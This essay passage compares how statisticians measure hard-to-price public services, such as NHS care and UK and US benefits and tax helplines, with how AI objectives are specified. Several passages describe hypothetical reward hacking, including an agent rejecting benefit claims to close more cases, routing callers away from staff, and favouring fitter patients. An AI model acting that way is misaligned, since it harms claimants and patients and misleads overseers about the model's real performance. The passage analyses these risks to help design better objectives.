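# What hard-to-measure public service outputs teach about specifying AI objectives

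## What is the output of a service that has no price?

A non-market service is one that a government or charity supplies free or well below cost. The usual examples are state hospitals and schools, benefits offices, police forces and armies. In the United Kingdom such public services account for about a fifth of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). *The Welfare Implications of Public Goods* (Foxton, Grice and colleagues, 2018) puts the share at 19 to 24 per cent in the other G7 countries, except the United States, where it is around 14 per cent.

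When a public service has no price, there is no price to show what it is worth to its users, so statisticians, health economists and education researchers have had to construct numbers to stand in for that worth. People who design AI agents for the same services now do something similar. They have to define what it means to handle benefit claims or tutor pupils well, in a form a computer can score. The measurement fields have decades of experience with this problem, much of it bad. But AI designers build their numbers for a system to pursue, whereas statisticians build theirs to describe a service. That difference, more than any other, determines how much of the experience applies to AI.

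### What a price does

For a single product, the value of output is price times quantity. With several products the quantities alone are no use. Ten tonnes of coal and twenty tonnes of sugar do not make a meaningful thirty tonnes of anything, to take an example from the United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international manual for national accounts. Money values do add up. Bojke, Castelli and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the quality of NHS output*, accordingly write the output of a market sector as

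Y = Σ xⱼ pⱼ

where xⱼ is the volume of product j and pⱼ is its price. To measure growth, a statistician holds the prices fixed and lets only the volumes change.

Suppose a private eye clinic sells 100 sight tests at £20 and 10 cataract operations at £1,000. The next year it sells 110 tests and 12 operations. At the first year's prices, its output rose 18 per cent, from £12,000 to £14,200. A plain count of tests and operations rose only 11 per cent, from 110 to 122. The two figures differ because, at these prices, one operation counts as much as fifty sight tests.

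The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's independent review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) sets out the usual argument for trusting prices to set those proportions. In a competitive market, rivals who can make the product more cheaply pull its price down towards the cost of production, including a normal profit margin, while buyers who expect more benefit from it bid the price up. The price settles where it equals both the cost of production and the benefit the buyer expects.

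Prices also account for quality. If one car sells for twice the price of another, replacing the cheaper car with the more expensive one counts as doubling output. If a factory makes one sound brick in one period and two broken bricks in the next, its output has fallen by 100 per cent, because nobody will pay for a broken brick. The brick example comes from the economist Tony Atkinson, whose 2005 review still sets the principles for measuring UK government output.

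The argument holds only when there is real competition and buyers can judge what they are buying. A monopolist's price is a poorer guide to value, and so is the price of a treatment whose effects the patient cannot assess. So even in markets, the benchmark that statisticians try to imitate is approximate.

A free hospital or school has no prices to serve as a benchmark, so there are no ready-made weights for adding sight tests to operations and no evidence from buyers that either was worth its cost. Lequiller (2005) pointed out in *Measurement of non market volume output* that there is no reason to suppose a government supplies a free service exactly up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. The UK Statistics Authority suspects that costs understate value on average, since a government short of money would fund the most worthwhile things first. That conclusion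 assumes that governments put social welfare first in their decisions. Costs can also overstate value, because a clinic that does its patients no good still has costs.

Some services have no identifiable customer. Policing makes a whole community slightly safer (Watson, Hoskins and Ortega-Argilés, 2025, *Public Sector Productivity*), so it is hard to say who received a unit of it.

The founders of national accounting were unsure how to count services that have no price. According to Foxton and colleagues, Simon Kuznets proposed leaving public services out entirely, and John Hicks changed his mind at least twice. Their successors settled on the inputs-equal-outputs convention, which measures the volume of a service by the volume of resources used to provide it. The convention gives a figure for every service, but it fixes measured productivity growth at zero even if hospitals and schools become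 more or less productive.

### From inputs to outcomes

To do better than that, one has to decide what a service produces. In the standard vocabulary, inputs are the resources a service uses, activities are what its staff do, output is the service delivered to the user, and outcomes are the changes in people's lives that follow.

The United Nations chapter gives the example of a patient who needs a heart operation. The inputs are the time of the surgeon and other staff, the drugs, the electricity, and the wear on buildings and equipment. The activity is the operation. The output is the care the patient receives, to the extent that it benefits her. The outcome is her health afterwards, which also depends on whether she gives up smoking.

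For a course of lessons on fractions, the inputs include the teacher's working time, the classroom and the books, and the activity is teaching the lessons. The output is the teaching a pupil receives. Lequiller prefers to count it as pupils multiplied by hours of effective attendance, because time wasted in class serves no one and absent pupils learn nothing from the lesson. The outcome is what the pupil ends up knowing, which also depends on her own effort and motivation.

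Of the three services, a benefits office has the least obvious output. Suppose a man loses his job and applies for Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The inputs are caseworkers' hours and a computer system, and the activity is checking his income and rent. The output is a decision on his claim and the administration of his payments. British statisticians have measured this output by counting the case-files that officials process or maintain. The UK Statistics Authority treats fraud and error, timeliness and customer satisfaction as aspects of the output's quality.

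National accountants class the money itself as a transfer, not as output, because it moves purchasing power from taxpayers to claimants without adding any goods or services. If transfers counted as output, a country could double its GDP by giving everyone's earnings to someone else.

The outcome for this claimant might be that he keeps his home or finds work. The responsible ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions, has named finding work as an aim. DWP (2010) refers to helping people to work wherever they can. His chance of finding work depends partly on whether employers nearby are hiring.

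The literature uses the word "output" in different ways. The United Nations draft applies it to the benefits to the patient, which comes close to an outcome. Watson and colleagues describe a chain that runs from budgets to resources to "output activities" to outcomes, with no separate link for the service delivered. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures the output of most services by counting the activities they perform. Where it has the data, it then applies a quality adjustment, a factor that makes a better unit of service count for more. It is still worth distinguishing activities from output, because an activity can produce no output, as when a teacher gives a lesson to an empty room.

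Outcomes are what people care about, but they have many causes, so measuring them instead of the middle of the chain can credit a service with changes it didn't produce. Life expectancy has risen in most countries, and Foxton and colleagues report that health services account for only a minority of the gain, with better diets, less smoking and healthier surroundings mattering much more. A service has almost complete control over measures from the early part of the chain, but these may have little to do with anybody's welfare. Every measure of a public service falls somewhere between these two extremes, as does any score for an AI agent that does the service's work.

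### How an AI agent acquires an objective

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, such as reading a file, looking up a rule, drafting a letter and updating a record. Developers now usually build agents around a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of it. An agent's aims depend on its training, the tests its developers and buyers set for it, and the instructions it receives.

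In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the model attempts a task many times and a grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward signal. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the result, or another model that applies a list of criteria. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings so that the behaviour in high-scoring attempts becomes more frequent. The designer may have a detailed idea of good service, but only the parts that affect the number influence the adjustment.

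A success criterion is the test people use to judge whether the agent has done its job, on trial cases before release or on real cases afterwards. Scoring an agent does not change it, but a developer who tries twenty versions and releases the one with the best score has selected for the score, so a success criterion can work as a weak form of reward.

Instructions are text the agent receives when it starts work, such as "Decide claims under the current rules and refer doubtful ones to an officer." They can state a purpose in ordinary language. How faithfully the agent follows them depends on what its training reinforced.

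Suppose the designers of a benefits agent give it one point for every claim it closes within a fixed working period. The number of closed claims is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters, in this case whether people promptly receive the money the law entitles them to. The proxy is reasonable at first, because an agent that cannot finish a claim helps no one. But in some training attempts, the agent rejects an applicant over a missing document it could have asked for. Rejection is quick, so these attempts close more claims and earn more points, and the training algorithm makes this behaviour more common.

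This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal in ways that do not serve the purpose it stands for. The agent needs no malice or plan, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. An instruction to treat applicants fairly may restrain the behaviour, or it may be too weak to override a habit that training has rewarded thousands of times.

### Describing and rewarding

The statistician and the AI designer both care about a value they cannot observe directly, and both construct a number from things they can observe. Both numbers can be weighted sums. A statistician adds up operations and sight tests with weights that replace the missing prices, and a designer adds up points for claims closed and errors avoided with weights the designer chooses. The likeness does not hold for all AI work. A program can check directly whether a chess game is won or a formal proof is valid,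 which is much easier than checking whether a lesson helped a pupil, so in those cases the designer hardly needs a substitute measure.

Public service output figures are used differently from AI training objectives. The UK Statistics Authority describes the goal of output measurement as a dataset that is useful for analysis, and the ONS usually publishes its annual productivity figures about two years after the period they cover. Such figures can still affect behaviour because ministers and managers read them, and Foxton and colleagues warn that counting activities may create perverse incentives. But they affect it slowly, and through people who have professional standards and other concerns. In AI training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the agent itself in whatever direction raises its score.

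A statistician measuring output growth can tolerate a constant percentage error. If a measure overstates the worth of a service by a fifth in both years, the growth rate is still correct. Bojke and colleagues apply similar reasoning to hospitals. Ideally, one would compare a treated patient's health with what it would have been without treatment, but the latter is rarely observable. They instead accept a comparison of health before and after treatment, provided that the untreated course of the illness does not change from one year to the next.

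Training an agent undoes this sort of protection. The algorithm compares attempts, and those that benefit from an error in the measure outscore the rest, so the error grows as training continues. A proxy that tracked the goal closely in past records may still fail as a reward, because those records contain few examples of the behaviour the reward will produce.

Foxton and colleagues consider measuring a fire service's output by the number of fires it puts out. Better fire prevention would then appear as a fall in output. In the national accounts, this is an error in one series, and statisticians can revise the series, including past years, once they notice. If the same count were the reward for an AI system that divides a brigade's staff between safety inspections and fire engines, the system would score better by cutting inspections. Correcting the count later would not restore the buildings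 that had burned in the meantime.

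## What should be counted as one unit of service?

Under the inputs-equal-outputs convention, statisticians measure a ministry's output by its inflation-adjusted spending, so they don't have to decide what a unit of service is. Patterson (2009), in *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations*, pointed out two odd consequences besides zero productivity growth. Any increase in real spending justifies itself, because measured output always rises by the same amount. And if new equipment lets a hospital treat the same patients for less money, its measured output falls.

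To avoid this, statisticians have to count the services directly. They must decide where one unit ends and the next begins, and whether two units are worth the same. Some of the best-documented failures in the field began with a bad answer to one of those questions.

### From spending to counting

The 1993 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the United Nations' rulebook for measuring economies, recommended that countries count public services directly. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) was among the first to try, and from about 1998 it measured roughly two-thirds of British public service output, by value, this way.

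The results soon looked wrong. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services*, the estimated productivity of the directly measured services rose fairly steadily until 1997, then fell by more than 20 per cent in four or five years. Nobody could find other evidence of such a fall. Because the counts also fed into GDP, people began to doubt the GDP figures.

In late 2003 the National Statistician, Len Cook, asked Tony Atkinson to review the methods for measuring government output. *The Atkinson review* (Atkinson, 2005) concluded that counting output directly was right but that the ONS had done it badly. Two of its nine principles matter most here. Principle A is that statisticians should measure government output, as far as possible, by the same procedure as market output. Principle B is that they should adjust output for quality, taking account of the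 service's "attributable incremental contribution" to the outcome.

Under principle A, a hospital's output is a list of treatments with a weight for each, because the accounts measure a private clinic's output the same way. Under principle B, a treatment that leaves patients healthier counts for more, but only to the extent that the treatment caused the improvement.

Atkinson also wanted to change the units. In healthcare, he recommended moving towards counting whole courses of treatment. Patterson reports that in education, the ONS began to count pupils who attended school instead of pupils on the register. By 2009 the revisions had added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to government output growth between 1995 and 2005, which suggests that at least part of the apparent collapse came from how output was counted.

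### When are two services the same?

The two main rulebooks for producing comparable GDP figures across countries differ on whether to adjust counts of services for quality. The 2008 edition of the SNA recommends direct counts, adjusted for quality, for services that individuals receive, such as health and education. It accepts an input measure for collective services such as defence. The European System of Accounts 2010 (ESA 2010), which is law in the European Union, requires countries to count health and education services but bars them from adjusting the counts for quality in their main accounts.

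ESA 2010 discusses two criteria for deciding when two units of a free service are equivalent. On a unit-cost criterion, they are equivalent if they cost the same to provide. The reasoning is that citizens choose public services through their representatives and pay for them in taxes, and would not agree to pay different prices for services they regard as equal. On an outcome criterion, two services are equivalent if they have the same result, whatever they cost, because citizens do not inspect how a hospital produces its treatments.

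The drafters conceded that the outcome criterion often seems more relevant, but they kept outcome-based adjustments out of the main accounts because countries had not agreed how to define the outcomes. They asked, for example, whether it is better for a treatment to give a patient one extra year in good health or two extra years in bad health.

The UK Statistics Authority attributes the ban on quality adjustment to the EU budget. Member states contribute in proportion to their national income, so the EU wants them all to calculate it in the same way. This is a weak reason for the ban, because contributions depend on national income at current prices, and quality adjustment changes only the volume figures, which measure growth after removing price changes. Foxton and colleagues also objected that ignoring quality in every country does not make the figures comparable, because they understate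 growth where services improved and overstate it where services got worse.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed the same difficulty. Britain, which counts most of its public services, had the better method but appeared to do worse, recording a larger fall in GDP than countries that relied on inputs. Under the input convention, a closed school's output holds up even while it teaches nobody, because it still pays its teachers.

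Britain has since decided to stop following ESA 2010. In July 2023 the National Statistician accepted a recommendation to include quality adjustments in the national accounts, and the ONS plans to do so as it adopts SNA 2025, the latest edition of the UN rules.

The UK Statistics Authority's review of March 2025 examined public services one by one. The table shows the ONS's progress before and after the review. "Yes" means a robust estimate, "no" means a simpler method, and "research" means the review produced recommendations but no new figures.

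| Service | Direct count, June 2023 | Quality adjustment, June 2023 | Direct count, spring 2025 | Quality adjustment, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, education, public order and safety, adult social care, children's social care | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits administration | No | No | Yes (experimental) | Yes (experimental) |
| Tax administration | No | No | Yes (experimental) | Research |
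| Policing and immigration | No | No | Research | Research |
| Defence | No | No | Research | No |
| Environmental services | No | No | Research | Research |
| Other local government services | No | No | No | No |

A service can be listed as directly measured even when much of its output is guesswork. The ONS currently measures only 37 per cent of adult social care output and 71 per cent of children's social care output directly. It now measures about half of police output directly, and about two-thirds of public service output as a whole, roughly the same share as in 1998. Most of the work since then has gone into repairing existing counts.

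### How the cost-weighted activity index works

Once statisticians have their counts, they need weights to add them up. The usual substitute for a price is the cost weight, the average cost of providing one unit of the activity. The cost-weighted activity index is then

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ × (Σ cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ qᵢ,ₜ) / (Σ cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ qᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where Iₜ is the index in year t, qᵢ,ₜ is the number of units of activity i in that year, and cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the unit cost of that activity in the year before. Both sums use the earlier year's costs, so only a change in quantities can move the index. Statisticians call an index of this form a Laspeyres index.

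Suppose a hospital replaces 200 knees a year. In year 1 it keeps 100 patients in overnight, at £6,000 each, and sends 100 home the same day, at £4,000 each. In year 2 its surgeons learn to do more of the operations as day cases, so it keeps 50 patients in overnight and sends 150 home the same day.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient operations | 100 | 50 |
| Day-case operations | 100 | 150 |
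| Output with separate weights (£6,000 and £4,000) | £1,000,000 | £900,000 |
| Output with one shared weight (£5,000) | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |

With separate weights, measured output falls by 10 per cent, although the hospital has replaced just as many knees. If unit costs stay the same, spending also falls by 10 per cent, so measured productivity does not change, even though the hospital now does the same work for less money. The direct count therefore gives the same result as the old convention would have.

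Giving inpatient and day-case knee operations separate weights implicitly applies the unit-cost criterion, because it means counting them as different products on the basis of their different costs. The more finely a statistician divides activities by cost, the more closely measured output follows spending. If every patient were a separate category, weighted by what that patient cost, the index would hardly be a count of services.

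Giving all the operations the same weight removes the problem. In the example, this weight is £5,000, the average cost of all 200 operations in year 1. Output then stays level, spending falls by 10 per cent, and productivity rises by 11 per cent. The UK Statistics Authority calls such weights "equivalised", and the ONS introduced them for England in spring 2025. The ONS pools inpatient and day-case operations in the same Healthcare Resource Group, a category of clinically similar treatments that hospitals use for billing. It adds outpatient operations only where the health service pays the same tariff for them.

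The ONS now does something similar for ambulances, giving the same average weight to clinical advice by phone, treatment on the spot, and treatment followed by a drive to hospital. Output therefore does not fall when crews avoid an unnecessary journey.

Shared weights can hide harm to patients. The UK Statistics Authority says weights should be equal if patients' characteristics and needs are the same. The ONS relies on Healthcare Resource Groups to meet that condition, but two patients in one group can still differ. If a hospital sends home a frail patient who should have stayed overnight, the operation still counts in full, at a lower cost. Only a separate adjustment for the patient's health could show the harm.

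### Units that split and units that merge

The knee example counts one operation as one unit, but the unit is often less clear in hospital records. The ONS counts most inpatient care in finished consultant episodes, each of which covers a patient's time under one senior doctor. An elderly woman who breaks her hip may start under a surgeon and then move to a specialist in old-age medicine, so her single hospital stay counts as two episodes. A hospital that transfers patients more often therefore records more activity, whether or not the transfers help anyone.

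Researchers at the University of York avoid this by linking each person's records and counting the whole hospital stay as one unit. The UK Statistics Authority recommended that the ONS look at the costs and benefits of doing the same. The ONS still counts episodes, two decades after Atkinson recommended counting whole courses of treatment, partly because person-level records take longer to obtain and process.

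Counting bed days caused a similar error. Until the financial year ending in 2019, the health service's cost data listed "excess bed days", the time patients spent in hospital beyond the expected period, as a separate activity. When an infection kept a patient in for another week, measured output went up. The ONS has removed excess bed days from its activity figures going back to the financial year ending in 2015 and included their cost in the cost of the treatments.

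In benefits administration, counting case files can understate productivity. The UK government merged six older benefits into Universal Credit to remove duplicate work, so a household that once had several case files now had one. The UK Statistics Authority calculated that, if all files cost the same and inputs stayed constant, the old count of case files could show a fall in productivity of up to 86 per cent.

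In 2018 the ONS stopped using the statistic and went back to using inputs as the measure of output. It had planned to build a replacement quickly, but the pandemic diverted its staff, and the new measure did not appear until 2025.

For Universal Credit and the benefits it replaced, the new measure uses benefit weights. The formula is the same as for the cost-weighted index, but with the average payment for each type of claim in place of the unit cost. Suppose a household used to receive £400 a month for housing and £300 for unemployment, through two files that cost £50 each to run. It now receives £700 through one Universal Credit file that costs £60 to run.

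- A count of files falls by half.
- With cost weights, output falls by 40 per cent, from £100 to £60. Inputs fall by just as much, so productivity does not change.
- With benefit weights, output stays at 700. Inputs fall by 40 per cent, so productivity rises by two-thirds.

Only the last result matches what happened to the household and the office.

Officials moved the simplest claims to Universal Credit first and the harder ones later, so the average claim became more complex over time. A household with children and high rent has more entitlements than a single person without either, and its claim takes more work. The ONS therefore adjusts its count of Universal Credit claims for the number of entitlements in each.

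With these changes, the Office for National Statistics' *Public Services Productivity Review, impact of improved methods* (2025) revised annual productivity growth in benefits administration between 2010 and 2019 from minus 0.5 per cent to plus 1.0 per cent. Over nine years, that turns a fall of about 4 per cent into a rise of about 9 per cent, although the offices and the claims they handled were the same.

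Benefit weights are still a rough solution. A small disputed claim can take far longer than a large simple one. The UK Statistics Authority assumed that larger awards mean more work, but acknowledges that it had no evidence on how the mix of claims affects administrative cost. The payments serve only as weights because the money is a transfer, not output.

### Counting the work of a phone or chat agent

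People who run automated agents for public services also have to choose a unit. They commonly count cases closed, tasks completed, or calls "contained" (ended without reaching a human). Each of these can count what a member of the public would regard as one problem as several, or several problems as one.

Suppose a woman rings about a missing payment. An automated agent tells her to upload a form and ends the call. She rings again and gets the same answer, and on the third call she reaches an official who finds the payment. A call count shows three calls, two of them "contained", meaning handled without an official. The agent gets credit for both calls in which it failed her, much as a hospital used to earn credit for an infection. If it had found the payment, corrected her address and cancelled a mistaken deduction in a single call, it would have got credit for only one call.

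The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, has automated much of its national phone line. Its new phone platform includes a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 financial year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. The agency reported that it had "served" 68 million callers that year, 65 per cent more than the year before, and automation accounted for about half of those callers.

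According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), SSA counted callers as "served" by automation if they used the automated system and never went through to an employee. It counted them as having abandoned the system if they hung up before giving any response or completing a task. Under these definitions, a caller who picks a menu option, hears nothing useful and hangs up appears to count as served.

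Until April 2025 the agency also counted menu responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked how to replace a Social Security card and then where to find a local office was counted twice. The auditors vouch for the count of automated calls from May to September 2025, but the year's total also includes the seven months before that. The comparison with 2024 is even less reliable, because the agency used a different phone platform for most of that year and the auditors did not check its data.

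The agency had one direct measure of whether callers got what they needed, a survey after each call, but it offered the survey only to people who had spoken to an employee. Of those who answered, 87 per cent said the first contact had resolved their issue. That figure excludes callers who dealt only with automation, though they could leave feedback on the agency's website.

John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called for his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later demand back. KFF Health News reported that the chatbot gave stock answers to questions he had not asked, until it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person. If he had given up after the first stock answer, he would probably have been counted as served. This is one anecdote, and the agency's figures cannot show how common such calls are.

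Reported waiting times also depended on a definition. For its headline figure, the average speed of answer, the agency recorded a wait of zero if a caller accepted the first offer of a callback, although people waited an average of 109 minutes for callbacks over the year. In June 2025 the headline figure was 13.3 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

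The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) reports that auditors found the agency's published metrics accurate and its service improved. There is good evidence for some improvement, since the average wait on hold fell from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 19 minutes in September 2025. But "accurate" meant only that the auditors got the same figures when they recalculated them from the agency's data. They did not test whether the 35 million callers whom automation "handled" had got any help.

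The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used an even looser definition of success. Its unit for unpaid taxes runs a chatbot that can transfer people to a live chat with an employee, who records the outcome when the chat ends. The code for success, "resolved or deflected", covers both chats in which the taxpayer got an answer and chats in which the employee referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.

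The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, describes records that left even the number of chats uncertain in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). The reports for 2023 and 2024 showed 613,056 live chats but 635,684 outcome codes, because some employees chose several codes for one chat and others chose none. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once on a system that allowed three.

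The auditors found that 46 per cent of live chats ended as "resolved". Their count included people who gave up before reaching an employee, whom the IRS leaves out of its own analysis. Leaving them out raises the rate by 12 points, to about 58 per cent. The rate therefore depends on whether a person who gave up in the queue counts as a unit, which is a separate question from whether a referral should count as a resolution.

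The IRS knew even less about the chatbot. It asked users whether the answers had helped and told them it was collecting their replies to improve the service, but officials admitted to the auditors that they did not collect or review them. Even so, an internal document had linked a fall in phone demand to the chatbots. The auditors tried 53 search terms, and for 44 of them the chatbot either did not recognise the term or gave an inadequate response.

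The same problem arises with human staff when managers count only calls. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) reports that auditors judged the service poor in 52 (26 per cent) of 200 recorded calls that IRS staff had answered. A tally of answered calls would have included all 200, even the 13 in which the line dropped or the employee hung up before dealing with the taxpayer's issue.

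If a developer trained an agent on these counts, the easiest way for it to score well would be to refer everyone elsewhere if the reward were "resolved or deflected", or to keep callers away from employees if it were "served by automation". The audits are not evidence of such reward hacking. The IRS chatbot gave preprogrammed answers, and the auditors describe no system that learned from the counts. The agencies used the counts, if at all, to judge whether the service was working.

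### A better unit for an agent

The York researchers' use of the hospital stay as a unit suggests an alternative, which is to count one person's problem as one unit of service, from the first contact until the agency settles it, however many calls, chats and transfers that takes. A repeat call about the same missing payment would then add nothing to output. A referral would earn no credit until somebody acted on it, and if people gave up, their problems would stay in the total as unsettled.

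The weights would have to be equal across channels, for the same reason that the two kinds of knee operation share a weight. If a chatbot's answer counted for less than an official's because it cost less, a successful switch to automation would look like a fall in output. But equal weights make sense only where callers get equivalent help from both, and the American agencies had little information about whether they did.

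The weights would also have to reflect difficulty, or an agent could look good by taking the easy cases. An office with 80 simple claims that take an hour each and 20 complex ones that take five hours each would handle 100 claims in 180 staff hours. If an AI agent took over all the simple claims, the staff would be left with 20 claims and 100 hours of work. Their claims per hour would fall by 64 per cent, although nobody was working more slowly, and the agent's figures would look excellent. The ONS had a similar problem when the simplest claims moved to Universal Credit first.

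Counting whole problems is slower and more expensive than counting calls, because the agency has to link each person's records across channels and then wait to see whether that person comes back. A statistician who publishes two years after the event can wait, but a developer who trains an agent on thousands of attempts a day wants a score as soon as each call ends, before anyone knows whether the caller will have to ring again.

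## How is the quality of healthcare turned into a number?

Counting hospital stays measures how much work a hospital did, but a stay that ends in recovery counts the same as one that ends in death. To adjust output for quality, as Atkinson recommended, statisticians need to measure how much better off patients are. Economists at the University of York built the main measure for England's National Health Service (NHS), and the ONS uses their data in its figures.

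### The quality-adjusted life year

Health economists usually measure the benefit of treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They calculate QALYs by multiplying years of life by a health score, on which 1 is full health and 0 is death.

Bojke and colleagues give the example of a woman who needs an urgent heart operation. Without it she can expect to live one year with a health score of 0.4, which is 0.4 QALYs. With it she can expect five years at 0.6, which is 3 QALYs. The operation therefore produces 2.6 QALYs.

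The health score often comes from a questionnaire called EQ-5D, on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. Researchers convert the answers to a score using the preferences of the general public. If people consider six years in full health as good as ten years in a certain state, that state scores 0.6.

With such figures for every patient, a statistician could add up the QALYs a health service produced and compare one year with the next. No health service, including the NHS, routinely collects these figures. The York team therefore estimates the health gain from records that hospitals already keep, and fills the gaps with assumptions.

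### The York formula, term by term

For each type of hospital treatment, the York team estimates a gain per patient, G:

G = (a − k) × [(1 − e^(−r₁L))/r₁ − (e^(r₂w) − 1)/r₂]

Here, a is the share of patients who survive, k is average health before treatment divided by average health after it, L is remaining life expectancy in years, and w is the waiting time in years. The discount rates r₁ and r₂ make distant years count for less and long waits count for more. The quality adjustment is this year's G divided by last year's. If G rises by 2 per cent, each treatment of that type counts as 2 per cent more output.

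The first bracket combines survival with the change in health. If everyone survives and health doubles, k and the bracket are both 0.5, meaning that half the health patients have after treatment is new. Deaths reduce a, which reduces the gain.

For the heart patient, k is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 0.67. If she is certain to survive and we ignore discounting and waiting, the formula gives her five years at an extra 0.2, which is 1 QALY instead of 2.6. The formula compares her health after the operation with her health before it, as if she would otherwise have lived all five years at 0.4. This shortcut is acceptable only for measuring growth from year to year.

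The weakest term is k. When Bojke and colleagues described the method in 2018, hospitals surveyed patients' health before and after only four operations: hip replacement, knee replacement, hernia repair and varicose vein removal. These patients made up less than 2 per cent of the total. For nearly all other patients, the team set k at 0.8 for planned care and 0.4 for emergencies, and used the same values every year.

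The choice of constant has a large effect on how much survival matters. Suppose survival rises from 97 to 98 per cent.

| | k = 0.8 (planned) | k = 0.4 (emergency) |
|---|---|---|
| a − k before | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| a − k after | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Increase | 5.9% | 1.8% |

One extra survivor per hundred patients raises measured quality three times as much when the treatment is assumed to improve health less, because the increase is a larger share of a smaller gain.

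The standard assumption of 0.8 is about right for some operations but much too high for others. Surveys used in *Productivity of the English National Health Service* (Arabadzhyan, Castelli and colleagues, 2021) gave ratios of 0.74 for hernia repair and 0.88 for varicose veins in the 2017/18 financial year, but 0.34 for hip replacements and 0.40 for knee replacements in 2018/19. A ratio of 0.34 means that about two-thirds of a hip patient's health after the operation is new, whereas the standard assumption would make it one-fifth. Nobody knows which of these operations the rest of planned care resembles.

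### The surveys that ran out

These questionnaires are called patient-reported outcome measures, or PROMs. NHS England's *Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs)* describes them as short forms that patients fill in before and after a procedure. They are the only part of the York adjustment in which patients report how they feel, and they have been getting steadily less useful.

The hernia and vein surveys ended first. Then response rates fell for the hip and knee surveys, according to NHS England's *[MI] Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) in England, Final 2024/25 data*. Between 2015/16 and 2024/25, hip replacements rose from 77,000 to 90,000, while completed follow-up forms fell from 50,000 to 30,000. For knees, operations rose from 84,000 to 116,000, while forms fell from 59,000 to 35,000. NHS England also had trouble processing the data on its old computer systems, and downgraded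 the latest release from an official statistic to "management information".

Among those who replied, 86 per cent of hip patients and 73 per cent of knee patients felt "much better". But NHS England makes participation voluntary, and the two-thirds of hip patients who sent no follow-up form may have done worse or better, so the results could be biased. The UK Statistics Authority reports that the ONS rejected a different patient survey, the Friends and Family Test, because NHS England advised that voluntary replies would probably be biased.

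The results have also become erratic. *Productivity of the English National Health Service* (Castelli, Nazerai and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio for knee replacements of 0.39 in 2021/22 and 0.07 in 2022/23. With survival close to 100 per cent, that change alone would make each knee operation count for about 50 per cent more. Surgeons are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so a change in who replied or a fault in the data seems a better explanation.

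Castelli and colleagues had no survey results for their latest estimates, which compare 2022/23 with 2023/24, because NHS England had paused the release of the results. They set k at 0.8 for all planned care, including hips and knees. The ONS had no survey results for 2023 either, and advises caution in comparing its figures with earlier years. The share of patients whose change in health was measured for these statistics has therefore fallen from under 2 per cent to zero.

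The measure of survival has also changed, though less conspicuously. Bojke and colleagues described it as survival for 30 days after admission, but the recent York updates use survival in hospital. A patient who goes home and dies a week later now counts as a survivor, so a hospital could improve its figure by discharging dying patients sooner.

### What moves the result

Castelli and colleagues also show what each term adds to measured growth in hospital inpatient output between 2022/23 and 2023/24.

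| Terms included | All inpatient care | Planned physical care | Emergency physical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted activity only | 5.90% | 7.81% | 4.12% |
| + survival | 6.32% | 8.06% | 4.70% |
| + health before and after | 6.73% | 8.29% | 5.27% |
| + life expectancy | 8.00% | 9.40% | 6.70% |
| + waiting time | 8.02% | 9.45% | 6.70% |

Nobody measured any change in health, but the third row is still higher than the second because subtracting a constant k from survival magnifies the change in survival.

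Life expectancy accounts for 1.27 of the 2.12 points that quality adds. The York team estimates it by looking up the age and sex of the patients in each treatment group in national life tables, rather than by following patients to see how long they live. The life expectancy term therefore rises if patients are younger than the year before, or if people in general are living longer. The extra value is real, because a younger patient has more years in which to enjoy a new hip, but it isn't an improvement in the hospital's care.

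Waiting time, which patients and politicians care about a great deal, has almost no effect on the quality measure. The formula subtracts the wait from the years the patient has left to live. Someone with 22 years to live who waits three months has 21.75 years of benefit, ignoring discounting. If the wait doubles to six months, that falls to 21.5 years, a loss of 1.1 per cent. The UK Statistics Authority calls the effect in the ONS figures "trivial" for this reason. Its reviewers looked for a way to count the harm that waiting does to health. They found studies linking delay to a higher risk of death for some treatments, but not enough evidence to apply the link generally.

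The York team adjusts the quality of outpatient care only for waiting times. The 80th-percentile wait rose from 89 to 99 days, and measured output growth fell from 9.91 to 9.87 per cent.

York has also tried deducting emergency readmissions that better care might have avoided and two types of hospital infection, because both lead to extra treatment that would otherwise count as output. These readmissions rose by 13 per cent to about 314,000, but the two deductions together lowered growth in total NHS output only from 7.87 to 7.86 per cent.

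A formula like this can usefully describe a national health service even though several of its terms are crude, but it would be a bad reward signal. Suppose a hospital trained an AI agent to schedule operations and scored it on total G. With k fixed, the agent would get no credit for arranging the physiotherapy that gets patients walking again. It would score higher by moving younger and fitter patients to the front of the queue, and the waiting-time term would do little to stop it from leaving the others waiting.

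### Blood pressure and the GP's pay

The York team used a different adjustment for general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who provide most NHS care outside hospital. It counted a consultation as 30 per cent more valuable if the patient had heart disease, high blood pressure or a past stroke, and the practice recorded their blood pressure as 150/90 or lower.

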